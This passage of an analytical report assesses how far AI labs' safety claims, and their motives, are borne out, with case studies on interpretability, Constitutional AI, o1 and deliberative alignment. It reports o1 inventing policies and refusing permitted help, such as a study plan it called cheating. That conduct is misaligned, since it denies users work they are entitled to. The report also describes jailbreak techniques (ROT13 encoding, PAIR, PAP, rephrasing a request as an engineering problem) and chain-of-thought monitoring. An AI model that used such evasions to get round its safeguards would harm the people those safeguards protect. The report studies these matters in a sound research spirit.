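The benefit now looks even weaker. The researchers came to suspect that the LayerNorm restored performance partly by letting superposition back in, because it scales up the weak signals that SoLU shrinks. In a note added after publication, they also say they have become more pessimistic about the measure, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when it is very active and several others when it is less active, and their raters saw only the strong activations. *Interpretability isn't free*, an online post about SoLU, argues that the work hints at "an insoluble core to the problem", because sharing neurons between concepts is useful to a model. MoE-X is some evidence against such a general conclusion.

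The finished design gave up almost no performance, so the size of the sacrifice can't establish a safety motive. The order of the work is more informative. A team looking for performance would probably have dropped SoLU when it made models perform as if they were 30 to 50 percent smaller. This team kept it and looked for a way to remove the penalty. They also wanted the penalty to be small so that companies would adopt the design, because asking them to spend millions of dollars more for equivalent performance would be "a tough sell".

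### How interpretability research led to faster architectures

Researchers who pursue a result for safety reasons can't control what other people do with it. In 2022 Anthropic researchers studied induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. They argued that this mechanism accounts for most of a language model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

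Other researchers used the idea to build an alternative to attention. Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State space models instead carry a running summary forward, so the work only slightly more than doubles. But they were worse at language, and Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*.

They tested small models on two artificial tasks, which they credit to the work on induction heads. In the induction task, a model must recall the token that followed a special marker. In associative recall, it sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by "a", and should answer "2".

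| Model | Induction task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3, the new design | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Fu and colleagues concluded from these failures that state space models couldn't reliably remember a particular token or compare tokens across a text. They designed H3 to do both. Its perplexity on ordinary web text was 21.0 (lower is better), compared with 20.6 for a transformer and 24.0 for the better of the older state space models. A hybrid with two attention layers reached 19.6. Larger hybrids generated text 2.4 times as fast as transformers.

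In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) built on H3 and described their test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". At 335 million parameters, Hyena needed 20 percent less training computation to match a transformer, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25. If that gain applied to every model and nobody else would have found it, it would equal about three weeks of progress, given the 41-fold yearly growth in effective compute. On very long texts, of 64,000 tokens, Hyena ran 100 times as fast as an optimised version of attention.

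Interpretability was only partly responsible for these designs. *Zoology* (2023) calls the use of interpretability findings to design new architectures "mechanistic design", and it traces associative recall to psychological models of memory and to much older research on neural networks. Versions of the recall test were in use by 2014. Without the work on induction heads, Fu and colleagues could still have used the test, but they would have had less reason to think it mattered for language.

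### Should researchers publish interpretability findings?

H3 helped to start a debate about publication. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a 2023 forum post, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan propose "differential publishing", in which researchers would show work that could greatly advance capabilities to a small trusted group first and publish the rest widely. Hobbhahn and Chan suspect that better interpretability tools will be more useful for both alignment and capabilities. If so, the lack of harm so far might only mean that the tools weren't yet good enough to help anyone.

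The people they consulted disagreed about publication. Nate Soares wanted a large community that shares its findings only internally and promises not to use them to advance capabilities. Neel Nanda, who had worked on SoLU, thought the choice of research mattered more than publication rules and that secrecy would hold back a field that urgently needed to grow. Stephen Casper pointed out that many interpretability methods make models perform worse, and that these might be especially important to publish. Weight sparsity fits his description, because a competitor gains little from a design that needs at least 100 times the computation.

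*Interpretability externalities case study*, another forum post, presents H3 as a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. Chan replied that researchers had credited interpretability for earlier capability advances too, but that as far as he knew none had lasted as models grew. Another commenter answered that interpretability had produced just as few lasting improvements in alignment, and that more people were trying to use it for capabilities. He or she recommended studying models' values and other narrow safety questions, which help architecture designers less. Chan's 2023 assessment may no longer hold, because developers have since released much larger models that combine state space layers with attention, such as AI21's Jamba in 2024, though their release doesn't show how much they owe to interpretability.

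*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits detailed study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements". It urges researchers to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement, whereas Soares would see such a path as a reason for secrecy.

It makes sense to judge the risk of each finding separately. A general account of how transformers learn from their prompts helps anyone who wants to replace part of a transformer, while a description of the circuit that closes quotation marks in a tiny model helps almost nobody build a better model. The researchers may have had the same motives in both cases.

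### The designs side by side

In the table, "safety effect" means a gain in interpretability, because none of these studies measured a reduction in harm.

| Design | Stated motive | Cost paid | Safety effect shown | Capability effect shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Saving computation | No loss of performance | Cleaner neurons, but disputed evidence on whole experts | Much larger models at little extra cost per token |
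| Weight-sparse transformers | Understanding models, to support oversight | 100 to 1,000 times the computation, on small models | Circuits about 16 times smaller at equal performance | A large loss |
| MoE-X | Interpretability | None compared with dense models | Much better interpretability on chess and text | About equal to dense models |
| SoLU with LayerNorm | Interpretability, for safety | Almost none, after an initial 30 to 50 percent loss of effective size | 60 percent of neurons readable at a glance, up from 35, with little or no gain in the largest model | About none |
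| H3 and Hyena | Efficiency and longer texts | H3 alone slightly worse than a transformer | None | Faster on long texts, and 20 percent less training computation for Hyena |

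## How to read motive claims in lab publications

A motive claim is a statement that a developer chose a design for safety reasons. Few papers record a sacrifice as clear as choosing a design that needs at least 100 times the computation. More often, the only evidence of a motive is a list of reasons the developer wrote after the work had succeeded.

The motive behind a design doesn't change what the design does. If a company trains its chatbot to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions only because it fears bad headlines, the refusals protect people just as well as if the company had acted from conscience. Motive does help predict what the company will do next. A company that fears headlines will probably keep the refusals while journalists are interested, but it has less reason to fix a danger that only its own staff know about.

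### Ranking the evidence

The table lists five kinds of evidence for a motive claim, from strongest to weakest. The order is a rough judgement.

| Evidence | Why it helps | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct when safety and performance conflicted | The choice cost something | The cost may have been small, or a surprise |
| Reasons recorded before the results | Nobody could fit them to the outcome | Writing down a reason is cheap |
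| What the team measured, and what result would have stopped it | Shows what the team wanted to know | Teams often measure whatever is easy |
| Who funded and staffed the work | Shows whose goals it had to serve | The same people do safety and capability work |
| How the developer described it afterwards | Sometimes includes an inconvenient admission | The developer wrote it to persuade |

Reasons for a design choice may be recorded in grant proposals, experiment plans and dated posts. Christiano's 2023 explanation of why he had worked on RLHF was a recollection, published after the work had become famous. The 2017 paper, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", is better evidence because he and his co-authors described the problem of hard-to-define goals years before anyone could sell the solution.

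A team that wants a safety property should be able to name a result that would make it abandon the project. If only a fall in accuracy would have stopped the project, accuracy was probably the goal. By this standard, OpenAI's 2023 experiments on process supervision are weak evidence of a safety motive, since they measured only accuracy.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's best-known training method came with several motives at once. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without asking people to label which answers were harmful. Their method has five steps:

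1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply.
2. The researchers ask the model to criticise its answer, using one of 16 written principles picked at random, and then to rewrite it. In one example the model first recommends an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, then withdraws the advice and warns of legal trouble. They repeat this step four times for each prompt.
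3. They fine-tune a fresh model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model estimates which is less harmful according to one of the principles.
5. A reward model learns from these estimates, and reinforcement learning continues as in RLHF.

The principles make up the "constitution". AI feedback replaced human feedback only for harmlessness, so people still did much of the labelling. The reward model's training data combined 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

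Bai and colleagues state four aims:

| Stated aim | What they measured | Commercial value |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI to help supervise AI | How often models picked the better of two replies, on 438 questions | Cheaper than human labels |
| Harmless answers that aren't evasive | Crowdworkers' preferences between models | A more useful product |
| Principles that people can read | No test of whether reading them helps anyone predict the model | Some, with customers and regulators |
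| Faster changes to the training objective | No timings, but no human labels for harmlessness | Saves time and money |

A company with no interest in safety could have wanted all four aims, so the list alone is weak evidence of motive. Other parts of the paper are more informative. Anthropic had reported in a paper earlier in 2022 that its assistant often refused controversial questions and could get stuck giving evasive replies. So Bai and colleagues chose the second aim to address a documented problem and didn't invent it to suit their results.

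"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" reports that large models did almost as well when asked to rewrite a response without criticizing it first, and that many of the criticisms were inaccurate or overstated. The paper kept the criticism step anyway because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent. This supports the paper's claim that transparency was one of its aims, although the step required only some extra computation.

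Bai and colleagues admit that their method has two dangers. It makes "pernicious systems" easier to train, since it can instil bad behaviour as easily as good. It also reduces the need for human feedback, so developers might release models that people have hardly observed. A team writing only for publicity would probably have left these dangers out.

The effect on safety needs a separate assessment. Bai and colleagues compared models of the same size and found that those trained with the new method gave less harmful answers at a given level of helpfulness. This is close to a matched-capability comparison, and better than most safety papers provide. But the crowdworkers who judged the models had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The older human labels used to train the baseline predate that instruction and probably rewarded evasiveness, so some of the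 new method's advantage may come from the change in instructions.

A second measure avoids this problem but provides weaker evidence. A model trained on people's ratings of harmfulness scored answers to 64 hand-picked prompts. Harmfulness scores fell during training for both the new method and the baseline, but Bai and colleagues warn that they may not be well calibrated. The safest conclusion is that AI feedback reduced harm about as well as human feedback did, with fewer evasive answers.

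"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" offers little basis for predicting how Anthropic will act when safety would make a product worse or more expensive, because its method made the product better and cheaper to train. It is also uncertain how much difference the paper made, since Bai and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had already published methods "very similar" to the supervised part of theirs.

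### Why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. Users could see a summary of the model's chain of thought, but not the original. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives OpenAI's reasons for hiding the original, one of which was commercial.

OpenAI's safety argument was that it might one day want to read the chain of thought for signs that a model was manipulating a user. That works only if the model writes its reasoning freely, so OpenAI could not train the reasoning to follow its content policies. Without that training, the reasoning might contain things that OpenAI did not want users to see. OpenAI wrote that it had decided to hide the raw text after weighing user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option to monitor the chain of thought, and it acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

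Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* also separated the safety reason from the competitive one. He took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop rivals from training their own models on o1's reasoning. As a developer who builds software on language models, he was unhappy with the decision.

The two reasons support different parts of the policy:

| Possible choice | Does the monitoring reason favour it? | Does the competitive reason favour it? |
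|---|---|---|
| Not training the reasoning to look acceptable | Yes | No |
| Hiding the raw reasoning from users | Partly | Yes |
| Continuing to monitor it after release | Yes | No |
| Letting outside safety researchers read it in confidence | Yes | No, because of the risk of leaks |

Monitoring doesn't in itself require secrecy, because OpenAI could read the chain of thought even if users could too. Secrecy could still help indirectly, because if users saw offensive or alarming reasoning, the company would come under pressure to train it away, which would make the monitor less reliable. This is a reasonable concern, but the competitive reason explains the secrecy more simply.

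OpenAI's later conduct supports the monitoring reason it gave for hiding the reasoning. In 2025 it published its experiments on monitoring and warned developers against putting strong training pressure on the reasoning. It has since listed chain-of-thought monitoring among several layers of protection for its agents, alongside safety training and behavioural testing. So OpenAI did use the option it had wanted to keep, which makes it more likely that the safety reason was sincere. But even a sincere reason may not have changed the decision, since competition alone might have led OpenAI to hide the reasoning.

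To predict what a lab will do, it helps to ask how it would act if its safety and commercial reasons no longer supported the same choice. Suppose rivals found another way to copy o1's abilities, so that hiding its raw reasoning no longer had any commercial value. If OpenAI then published the reasoning, competition had probably been the main reason for hiding it. If monitoring became expensive and OpenAI kept doing it, that would be good evidence that safety mattered to the company.

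OpenAI's whole list of reasons is more believable because it includes competitive advantage, which the company had no obvious obligation to mention. Critics who treat such an admission as proof of bad faith give companies a reason to leave it out next time.

### When a developer calls a model its safest

OpenAI also published a table of safety results with o1-preview. These are some of them, with two capability scores from the same page:

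| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to ordinary harmful prompts | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Safe answers to jailbreaks and other difficult prompts | 71.4% | 93.4% |
| StrongREJECT, a jailbreak test (higher is safer) | 0.22 | 0.84 |
| Helpful answers to harmless requests that look suspicious | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 60.3% | 85.5% |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 50.6% | 73.3% |

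The row on harmless requests is a useful control, because a model could improve the three rows above it by refusing everything. But the table has no control for capability. OpenAI made the model much better at reasoning and also taught it the company's safety rules, and a comparison with GPT-4o can't separate the effects of these two changes. OpenAI credited some of the improvement to reasoning ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues found that more capable chat models were, if anything, slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks, so capability alone might not have produced such a gain, but their models did not reason at length before answering. The right comparison would be with an equally good reasoning model that had not learned the safety rules.

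The same problem can arise with a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and risks. If the developer calls the model its "safest" or "best aligned" so far, the comparison is normally with an older and weaker model. A more useful comparison is with a version of the new model without the latest safety training, or at least with the trend across earlier models. If failures had been halving with every release, one would expect another halving by default.

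A lab's "best aligned" model can also be more dangerous than its earlier ones. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 2 of every 1,000 tasks and a new one in 1 of every 1,000. If companies used the old model to draft emails but give the new one access to their bank accounts, each of the new model's failures can do far more damage. "Best aligned" describes how often the model misbehaves, while the total risk also depends on what the model can do and what people let it do.

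### Three sources of safetywashing

Bad faith is only one explanation for an exaggerated safety claim. Ren, Basart and colleagues describe three ways in which safetywashing comes about.

Safety by association happens when people count research as safety work because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. Ren and colleagues write that some of this work would look like an ordinary capabilities paper if it had a different framing and different authors. This can happen without anyone intending it. A researcher who moves from an alignment team to a product team may continue the same project, and readers will then describe it differently. One remedy is to read the abstract without the names and ask which field the paper seems to belong to.

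Companies try to look responsible in their public relations by reporting safety scores that rise with capability. Ren and colleagues think this is more common when a company faces public pressure or scrutiny from regulators. An observer can check whether a company reports the same tests for each release or only those that improved.

The third source is grant applications. Researchers seeking money from a safety funder have a reason to describe capability work in that funder's terms. They may come to believe the description, and funders who reward such descriptions will receive more of them.

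Ren and colleagues didn't measure how common these patterns are, so they are plausible explanations, not findings. The critics also have interests, since most of the paper's authors worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does its own safety research and competes with other groups for attention and funding. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the centre and co-wrote the paper, was the lead author of all three methods it cites as examples of differential progress. They may still be good examples, but his connection to them could also have influenced the choice.

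### Additionality

AI safety needs a test that people already use to assess environmental claims. They call a benefit additional if it would not have occurred anyway. Suppose a landowner sells carbon credits for leaving 1,000 tonnes of carbon in a forest, but would otherwise have cut down only a tenth of the trees. Only 100 tonnes are additional, so the credits overstate the benefit tenfold. Measuring the carbon more precisely wouldn't reveal the problem, because all 1,000 tonnes really are in the trees.

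When carbon assessors apply the counterfactual baseline, they often also ask whether the project would have been profitable without the credits. The equivalent question for AI is whether the developer would still have done the work without any reward for appearing safe, such as grants, good publicity or lenient regulators. Anthropic would probably still have wanted something like Constitutional AI, because it reduced the need for human labels and made the assistant more useful. OpenAI would have had little commercial reason to train weight-sparse transformers.

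The test can be wrong about motive. A developer who sincerely cares about safety may choose a method that pays for itself so that other companies will copy it, and that work would fail the test. Baselines are also easy to manipulate. A landowner paid to preserve a forest can claim to have planned to cut it all down, just as an AI company can claim that a less careful rival would have built the same model.

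### "Not a safe AI company"

That claim about rivals has been central to the debate over Anthropic. The company has long argued that powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part, so it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to those who care less. It also argues that some safety research needs the most capable models, and that a leading company can influence industry standards and government policy.

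On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), a signed statement concluding that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company uses "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public, has weakened its safety pledges, and has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests.

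The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), which announced the statement, said that the company's conduct did not match its branding. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the centre objected in particular that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. It also objected that in February the company dropped the unilateral pause commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

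Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the share sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. They counted over 1,000 signatories within a week, including Nate Soares, who wanted interpretability researchers to share their findings only privately, and Geoffrey Irving, who built OpenAI's first team for RLHF on language models. The signatories also include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Hendrycks acknowledged that they "disagree on almost everything". Their number is therefore good evidence of widespread distrust but weaker evidence for any particular charge, since an accelerationist and a safety researcher may have signed for opposite reasons.

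The most serious charge is that Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause, because those commitments concerned what it would do when safety and performance conflict. A pledge to pause matters only when pausing would set the company back, and Anthropic gave up the pledge while its commercial success was growing. A defender could reply that a company that pauses alone lets less careful rivals take the lead. That reply is consistent with Anthropic's case for building frontier models, but the same argument applied when the company made the pledge.

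Warning about a technology while racing to build it is weaker evidence of insincerity, because someone who believes that others will build it anyway can consistently do both. Whether doing both is wise depends on how much Anthropic speeds up the race and how much safer it makes the outcome, and the statement includes no estimate of either.

The evidence on lobbying is mixed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) examined Anthropic's leaked draft AI bill. He found it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the bill it was based on, and not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

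Mowshowitz also credits Anthropic with taking bold stands, sometimes at substantial sacrifice, and with having a relatively strong safety culture, though he thinks that culture is still inadequate. In his view, a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough, and whether Anthropic is good enough depends on how hard the safety problem is. He thinks Anthropic might manage it if it mainly requires competence and care, but that the outlook is grim whichever company leads if it requires much more.

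An outside ranking fits this view. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Anthropic came first among nine companies in the 2026 AI Safety Index, led five of its six categories, and received a C+. The Future of Life Institute compiles the index, and Max Tegmark, its founder and chair, signed the statement against Anthropic. The ranking and the statement are compatible because a company can be "safer than its competitors" and still be "not a safe AI company."

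Evidence about motives also comes from industry insiders and from the companies' conduct. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and said that both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. His inside knowledge and willingness to give up his job make the claim more credible, but it is still one person's judgement. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers note that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their AI but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026, so their stated limits did not predict their conduct two years later.

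Anthropic's documents for investors can support either side of the argument about its motives. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company warned its position on safety could lead to a political backlash or disproportionate regulation. This suggests its safety position has drawbacks for the company. But companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and this warning also reminds investors of the company's safety brand.

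Going public puts new pressure on Anthropic. *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) reports critics' view that the listing will test the company's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. The best evidence about Anthropic's motives will therefore come from future decisions in which the safer choice would lower the share price.

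### Safety claims and consumer law

A regulator can examine a safety claim without determining the company's motive. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. A claim can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, even if the company believed it. The commission could therefore compare what a company told its customers with the company's own records of incidents and safeguards.

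### What funders, researchers and auditors can require

Funders can ask for reasons before there are any results. The National Science Foundation's 2023 programme excluded proposals whose safety benefit was mainly a by-product of better standard performance. It also required applicants to explain in plain language what they meant by safety, state the conditions under which it should hold, and describe how they would test it. NSF returned proposals without review unless they had a separate section on each of these. Projects with budgets above $800,000 had to include an experiment on an actual system.

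These requirements create a dated record that a reviewer can later compare with the published paper. The main weakness is the word "primarily" in the exclusion, which leaves reviewers to decide how much of a benefit comes from ordinary performance. Process supervision, as OpenAI tested it in 2023, would probably have failed. Constitutional AI would have had a better case, because Bai and colleagues measured harm as well as helpfulness. The programme stopped taking applications in January 2024.

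Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers report how closely scores on every new safety benchmark follow capability, and they want developers to claim better safety only when they have made differential progress. They also recommend repeating the calculation as training methods change, since a benchmark may not stay independent of capability. They expect popular benchmarks to erode the norm of comparing methods on the same model, though it remains common in some areas, such as research on detecting unusual inputs.

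Outside auditors can see unpublished evidence, such as dated plans, failed tests and discussions of whether to delay a release, which ranks highest in the table at the start of this section. The Safety Index is a much less thorough check because it relies on public information and what companies choose to provide. Its standards are also open to dispute. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises developers who release their models' weights and leave each customer to add suitable safeguards (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

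Auditing can become safetywashing if companies can choose a lenient auditor. The Fair Trade movement had a similar problem. When large companies became involved, its standards seem to have weakened, and weaker certification schemes multiplied. An audit is worth more if someone other than the company chooses the auditor, and if the auditor can publish an unfavourable result.

### How to word a fair accusation

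A missing capability control is a good reason to doubt a paper's safety claim, but a poor reason to accuse anyone of dishonesty. Suppose 10 of 100 safety papers are deliberately misleading, and 9 of those 10 lack a capability control. If half of the 90 honest papers also lack one, then 54 papers lack a control, and only 9 of them, or 17 percent, are misleading.

False accusations discourage work that helps both safety and performance, including cheap safeguards that many companies would adopt. If people make the accusation too often, it also carries less weight against companies that deserve it.

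Scholl's definition of safetywashing includes work that people misrepresent without knowing it, but most readers will take the word as an accusation of bad faith, so it is usually better to describe the gap in the evidence. For o1-preview, a fair criticism would be: "OpenAI reports that this model resists jailbreaks better than GPT-4o. It hasn't compared it with an equally capable model that lacked the new safety training, so we don't know how much that training contributed." This is easier for OpenAI to answer than an accusation of safetywashing, because it could run the comparison.

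An accusation about a developer's motives needs evidence of those motives, such as internal messages showing that a team knew its safety score merely tracked capability and removed the comparison that revealed this. The accuser should also give the developer a chance to respond and publish a correction if the response is convincing.

The statement against Anthropic criticizes both the company's actions and its motives. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy and see whether the company weakened its commitments. But the signatories also call its conduct a "reckless attempt to amass power", a claim about character and intentions that the policy documents can't establish.

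## A full attribution from start to finish: deliberative alignment

Deliberative alignment is safety training in which a model learns the text of safety rules and practises reasoning about them before it answers. OpenAI published the method in December 2024 and used it on o1 and o3, its early reasoning models. The method needs a model that already reasons well, so better reasoning and new safety training reached users in the same product. This makes it hard to assign credit for the results.

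### Learning the rules by heart

Earlier methods also used written rules, but only to decide which answers training should favour, so the model had to work out the rules from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the announcement of the method, describes a way to teach the rules directly:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. The researchers give this model a prompt together with the safety rules for that kind of prompt. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, and then an answer. A judge, which is another model with access to the rules, scores the results, and the researchers discard the poor ones.
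3. They delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what is left. The model now has to recall rules that it could previously read.
4. In reinforcement learning, the model answers more prompts and the judge supplies a reward.

No person writes or labels any of the answers. In OpenAI's example, a user wants an untraceable way to pay for a porn site so the police can't find them. The user hides the request in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses.

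A model too weak to decode ROT13 couldn't have refused for this reason, but it couldn't have helped the user either. So some of the danger the training removes comes from the same reasoning ability the training needs. The training doesn't remove all of this danger, since *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024) reports that o1 was still vulnerable to attacks that encode a request as mathematics.

Step 2 depends most on strong reasoning, because the model has to apply long rules to an unfamiliar case and explain the result. Step 4 needs a judge that can do the same. Step 3 is ordinary fine-tuning, which works on almost any model but will teach bad reasoning if the examples contain it.

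Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, tested how much the choice of model matters by putting safety rules into the prompts of three open models and telling them to reason about the rules. They then attacked the models with PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target complies. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

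| Model | No rules | Detailed rules | Short rules with example cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44% | 78% | 72% |
| Llama-3-70B | 34% | 59% | 55% |
| Deepthought-8B, a reasoning model | 84% | 56% | 48% |

The detailed rules made the two ordinary models much easier to trick and the reasoning model harder to trick. This is suggestive at best, because there was only one reasoning model and it started from a very high failure rate. The rules also made all three models less helpful with harmless requests.

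A developer can also have a strong model write the reasoning and train a weaker model on it. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tests this with seven teacher models and six student models. Larger teachers gave safer answers, but their students weren't reliably safer. Small teachers greatly reduced their students' general ability. A student with 14 billion parameters lost about half of its score on maths and knowledge tests after learning from a teacher with 1.5 billion.

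The students also kept some of their old behaviour. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, many prompts whose first answer had been unsafe got safe answers more than half the time. Someone who can repeat a question would therefore get an unsafe answer more often than a single-answer test suggests. The unsafe answers also resembled the original model's answers more closely than the safe ones did, as measured by the models' internal activity. Choosing the answer least like the original model's cut successful attacks by 28 to 35 percent on three benchmarks, but lowered general test scores by 8 to 11 percent.

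### The 2024 results

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) compares the finished o1 with GPT-4o, which had conventional safety training:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to standard harmful requests | 99% | 100% |
| Safe answers to difficult harmful requests | 71.3% | 92% |
| Safe answers in toxic conversations from real users | 94.5% | 98% |
| Help with harmless requests that sound dangerous (XSTest) | 92.4% | 94% |
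| Safe answers to harmful requests with images | 99% | 96% |
| Help with harmless requests with images | 48% | 96% |

On difficult requests, unsafe answers fell from 28.7 to 8 percent. The XSTest row shows that o1 didn't achieve this by refusing more harmless requests, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program.

In its announcement, OpenAI calls the overall result a Pareto improvement, meaning that the model got better both at avoiding harm and at helping with harmless requests. That is true of the text results, but with images, o1 refused far fewer harmless requests while giving slightly more unsafe answers, a trade-off most people would consider good.

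OpenAI also tested jailbreak resistance with StrongREJECT, counting only the most effective tenth of the known attack techniques for each prompt. The announcement reported that o1 combined jailbreak resistance and helpfulness better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Mowshowitz called the results better than he would have expected, but pointed out that people had designed these attacks against models without the new training. The tests couldn't show how well o1 would resist attackers who had studied how it reasons.

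A model that has learned to look for rules may also invent them. OpenAI used a monitor to check about 102,000 responses and their reasoning for signs of deception, and it flagged 180. In 91 of those, the model had made up a policy and withheld information to comply with it. For example, o1 refused to help a user with a study plan for a university application on the grounds that this would be cheating. These cases were rare, and OpenAI doesn't attribute them to deliberative alignment, but they are a plausible side effect of it.

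### Rules or reasoning?

The next check is whether the safety scores simply rise with capability. The system card allows a rough comparison within one model family. The smaller o1-mini answered only 7 percent of a set of factual questions correctly, against 47 percent for o1, yet it gave safe answers to 93.2 percent of the difficult harmful requests, slightly more than o1. So the safety score doesn't depend much on factual knowledge, though it may still depend on reasoning, which o1-mini is good at.

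As with o1-preview, a comparison with GPT-4o can't separate the effect of the safety training from that of better reasoning, and the models from Anthropic and Google differ from o1 in even more ways. The technical paper, *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024), does report ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. Guan and colleagues concluded from these that the supervised stage gives the model a strong starting point and that reinforcement learning then refines its reasoning about safety.

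OpenAI's announcement lacks an ablation comparing two versions of the helpful reasoning model from step 1. One version would get the full method. The other would get the same prompts, amount of training and chance to reason before answering, but would be trained only on good and bad answers, without the text of the rules. If the second version gave safe answers to 85 percent of the difficult requests, about 14 points of the 20.7-point improvement over GPT-4o would come from better reasoning and other changes, and about 7 from teaching the rules.

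Jin and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind. They fine-tuned copies of the same model on the same 500 harmful requests, changing only the replies it learned to write. They then attacked the fine-tuned models with PAIR and with PAP, which gives a harmful request a misleading justification. The table again shows successful attacks.

| What the model learned to write | Llama-3-8B, PAIR | Llama-3-8B, PAP | Deepthought-8B, PAIR | Deepthought-8B, PAP |
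|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 44% | 19% | 84% | 49% |
| A fixed refusal | 37% | 9% | 51% | 6% |
| Reasoning about detailed rules, as in deliberative alignment | 38% | 15% | 80% | 40% |
| Reasoning about short rules and example cases | 30% | 12% | 79% | 31% |

The fixed refusal protected the models at least as well as reasoning about detailed rules did. But it also made them refuse many harmless requests, which is the problem deliberative alignment is supposed to solve. If the same holds for larger models, deliberative alignment should get more credit for avoiding unnecessary refusals at a given level of safety than for preventing harm. That is a big assumption, because Jin and colleagues used small models, few examples and no reinforcement learning in this comparison.

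OpenAI has shown that it can run a controlled comparison on its own models. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method's successor, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. The supervised stage is similar, but reinforcement learning no longer rewards a correct decision to refuse or comply. The reward is

*reward* = *helpfulness* × *safety*,

with both scores between 0 and 1. A detailed but dangerous answer might score 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, a bare refusal 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and a safe partial answer 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so training favours the partial answer.

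Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in this part of their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90 percent of answers from the model trained with the successor method as safe, against 87 percent for the model trained to refuse. The reviewers found the first model's answer more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the second model's in 30 percent. This comparison isolates the benefit of the successor method, not of deliberative alignment itself.

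The same work exposed a weakness in o3. The model refused to explain how to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but answered in full when someone phrased the same request as an engineering problem. It had learned rules about which requests to refuse, and the rephrased version didn't look like one of those requests.

### Side effects on capability

Whether deliberative alignment has a large capabilities externality depends on what counts as part of the technique. OpenAI starts the safety work after training the model to reason. If only the safety steps count, the technique has no obvious way to make the model smarter. If the technique is defined as "reasoning models that know the rules", it includes o1's whole gain in reasoning. Epoch AI equated that gain, measured on difficult science questions, to about nine times the training compute.

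The narrow boundary is fairer, because OpenAI would have built reasoning models with or without the safety rules. It also excludes the safety benefits of reasoning itself, since a developer who leaves reasoning out of the capability gains must leave it out of the safety benefits too.

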